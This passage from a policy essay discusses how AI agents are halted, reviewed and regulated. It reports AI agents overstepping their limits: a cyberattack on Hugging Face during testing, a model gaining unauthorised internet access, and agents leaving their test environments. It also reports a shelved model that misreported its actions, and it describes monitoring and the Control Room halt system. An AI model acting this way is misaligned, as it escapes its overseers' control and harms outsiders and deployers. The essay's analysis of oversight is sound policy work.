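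The middle stage already carries risk. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal systems. Even research can harm outsiders. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the attack to a new aircraft falling on people during a test flight. A car company needs a state permit to test on California's public roads, but OpenAI decides for itself when a model is ready for its staff.

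After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It then restarted each type of work only when the computers involved met a new security standard, so a significant number of jobs were still on hold when OpenAI described the changes in August. It also expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

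On 20 September, a research model gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run continued for about two hours too long.

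OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that restarting required further attempts to break the system and proof that the gap was closed. OpenAI set these conditions and judged whether it had met them, much as Waymo did before its cars returned to the freeways in June.

In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. Every research job needs its permission before the model produces more output. After an order to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own software does. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. A monitoring model can also order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room,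 которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

If the furniture shop's agent malfunctioned and issued twenty $100 refunds a minute, the shop would lose about $1,200 if the agent were stopped after 35 seconds and $300,000 if it were stopped after two and a half hours. A halt system is useful, but it depends on an alarm. A daily spending limit of $2,000 is also useful because it would stop the refunds after one minute even if nobody noticed the fault.

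If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. That is reasonable for research, where a stopped experiment can wait. If OpenAI used the same design for public services, a failure could stop every customer's agent at once, including some that might be arranging hospital discharges.

OpenAI's release review has turned down at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved in September after planning to release it in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor on both, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Deployers depend on these qualities most, because written operating limits are less reliable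 when an agent goes beyond its task or misreports its actions.

The decision is good evidence that the review can stop a release, but it doesn't show whether the pass mark is high enough. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models, data and monitoring systems, and they will publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. This arrangement resembles the "effective challenge" called for in US banking guidance, except that OpenAI can presumably still release a model the assessors have criticised.

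### When a government steps in

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order the same month had called for a voluntary scheme and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

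The episode shows that a government can take an AI model out of service quickly, but the process was much less clear than California's, which provides published grounds for an order, a hearing and a way to get the order lifted. Export controls are meant to limit who abroad can get a technology, so they are a poor substitute for a safety procedure. In November, officials were still declining to give details of the voluntary scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

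The order also affected companies that had done nothing wrong. Any deployer whose agent ran on one of the two models had to stop it or switch to another model for 19 days. Switching models in a hurry is itself a major change, so a company that depends on an agent should test a second model in advance and have an operating envelope ready for it, possibly with lower limits.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes these powers. They are better suited to setting limits on these models than export controls are, because the law behind them was written for AI and allows measures short of withdrawing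 a model.

The powers may still not cover the most dangerous stage, the testing of unreleased models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law exempts such testing as research. This may be settled soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that left their test environments. California has sued OpenAI over the same kind of incident, but a lawsuit comes after the harm has happened.

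### Which parts of the vehicle and medical models transfer?

Graded restriction carries over best to general-purpose agents. A company can remove an agent's refund tool in seconds and leave it answering questions, whereas a car that can't use freeways may need a different route for every trip. Governments could likewise restrict one ability, or access for one group of users, before withdrawing a whole model.

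Predetermined change plans, like those the FDA approves, carry over only partly to general-purpose agents. A vendor can promise that each new model will pass certain tests of honesty and staying within its task, but not that it will handle the furniture shop's refunds or a hospital's discharge forms. Plans for these agents should therefore set two pass marks, one that the vendor meets before releasing the model and one that the deployer checks before switching to it.

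The rule that 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below one in 1,000 assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. That assumption is less safe for an agent that strangers can reach than for a car driving in fog, because people can look for the agent's weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. A fraudster who discovers one phrase that wins a refund can use it a thousand times the same afternoon. For such agents, a clean record should count for less and limits on total losses should count for more.

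Stopping also creates a different problem for a software agent than for a driverless car, which may block an ambulance. The agent may leave a task half finished, for example by cancelling a customer's old order without placing the new one. Kang and colleagues would require deployers to rehearse undoing reversible actions and to prepare a recovery plan for irreversible ones. A deployer could also require the agent to finish or reverse any linked pair of steps before it stops, unless the steps themselves are dangerous.

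An official's approval of each operating area is the arrangement that carries over worst. California has a small number of robotaxi companies, but any business can set up an agent in an afternoon, and no regulator could read the operating limits for all of them. Approval makes more sense for the most capable models, and for agents whose mistakes mainly hurt people outside the company, such as one that can cut off part of a hospital's network. The furniture shop can set its own refund limit, because it will lose the money if the limit is wrong.
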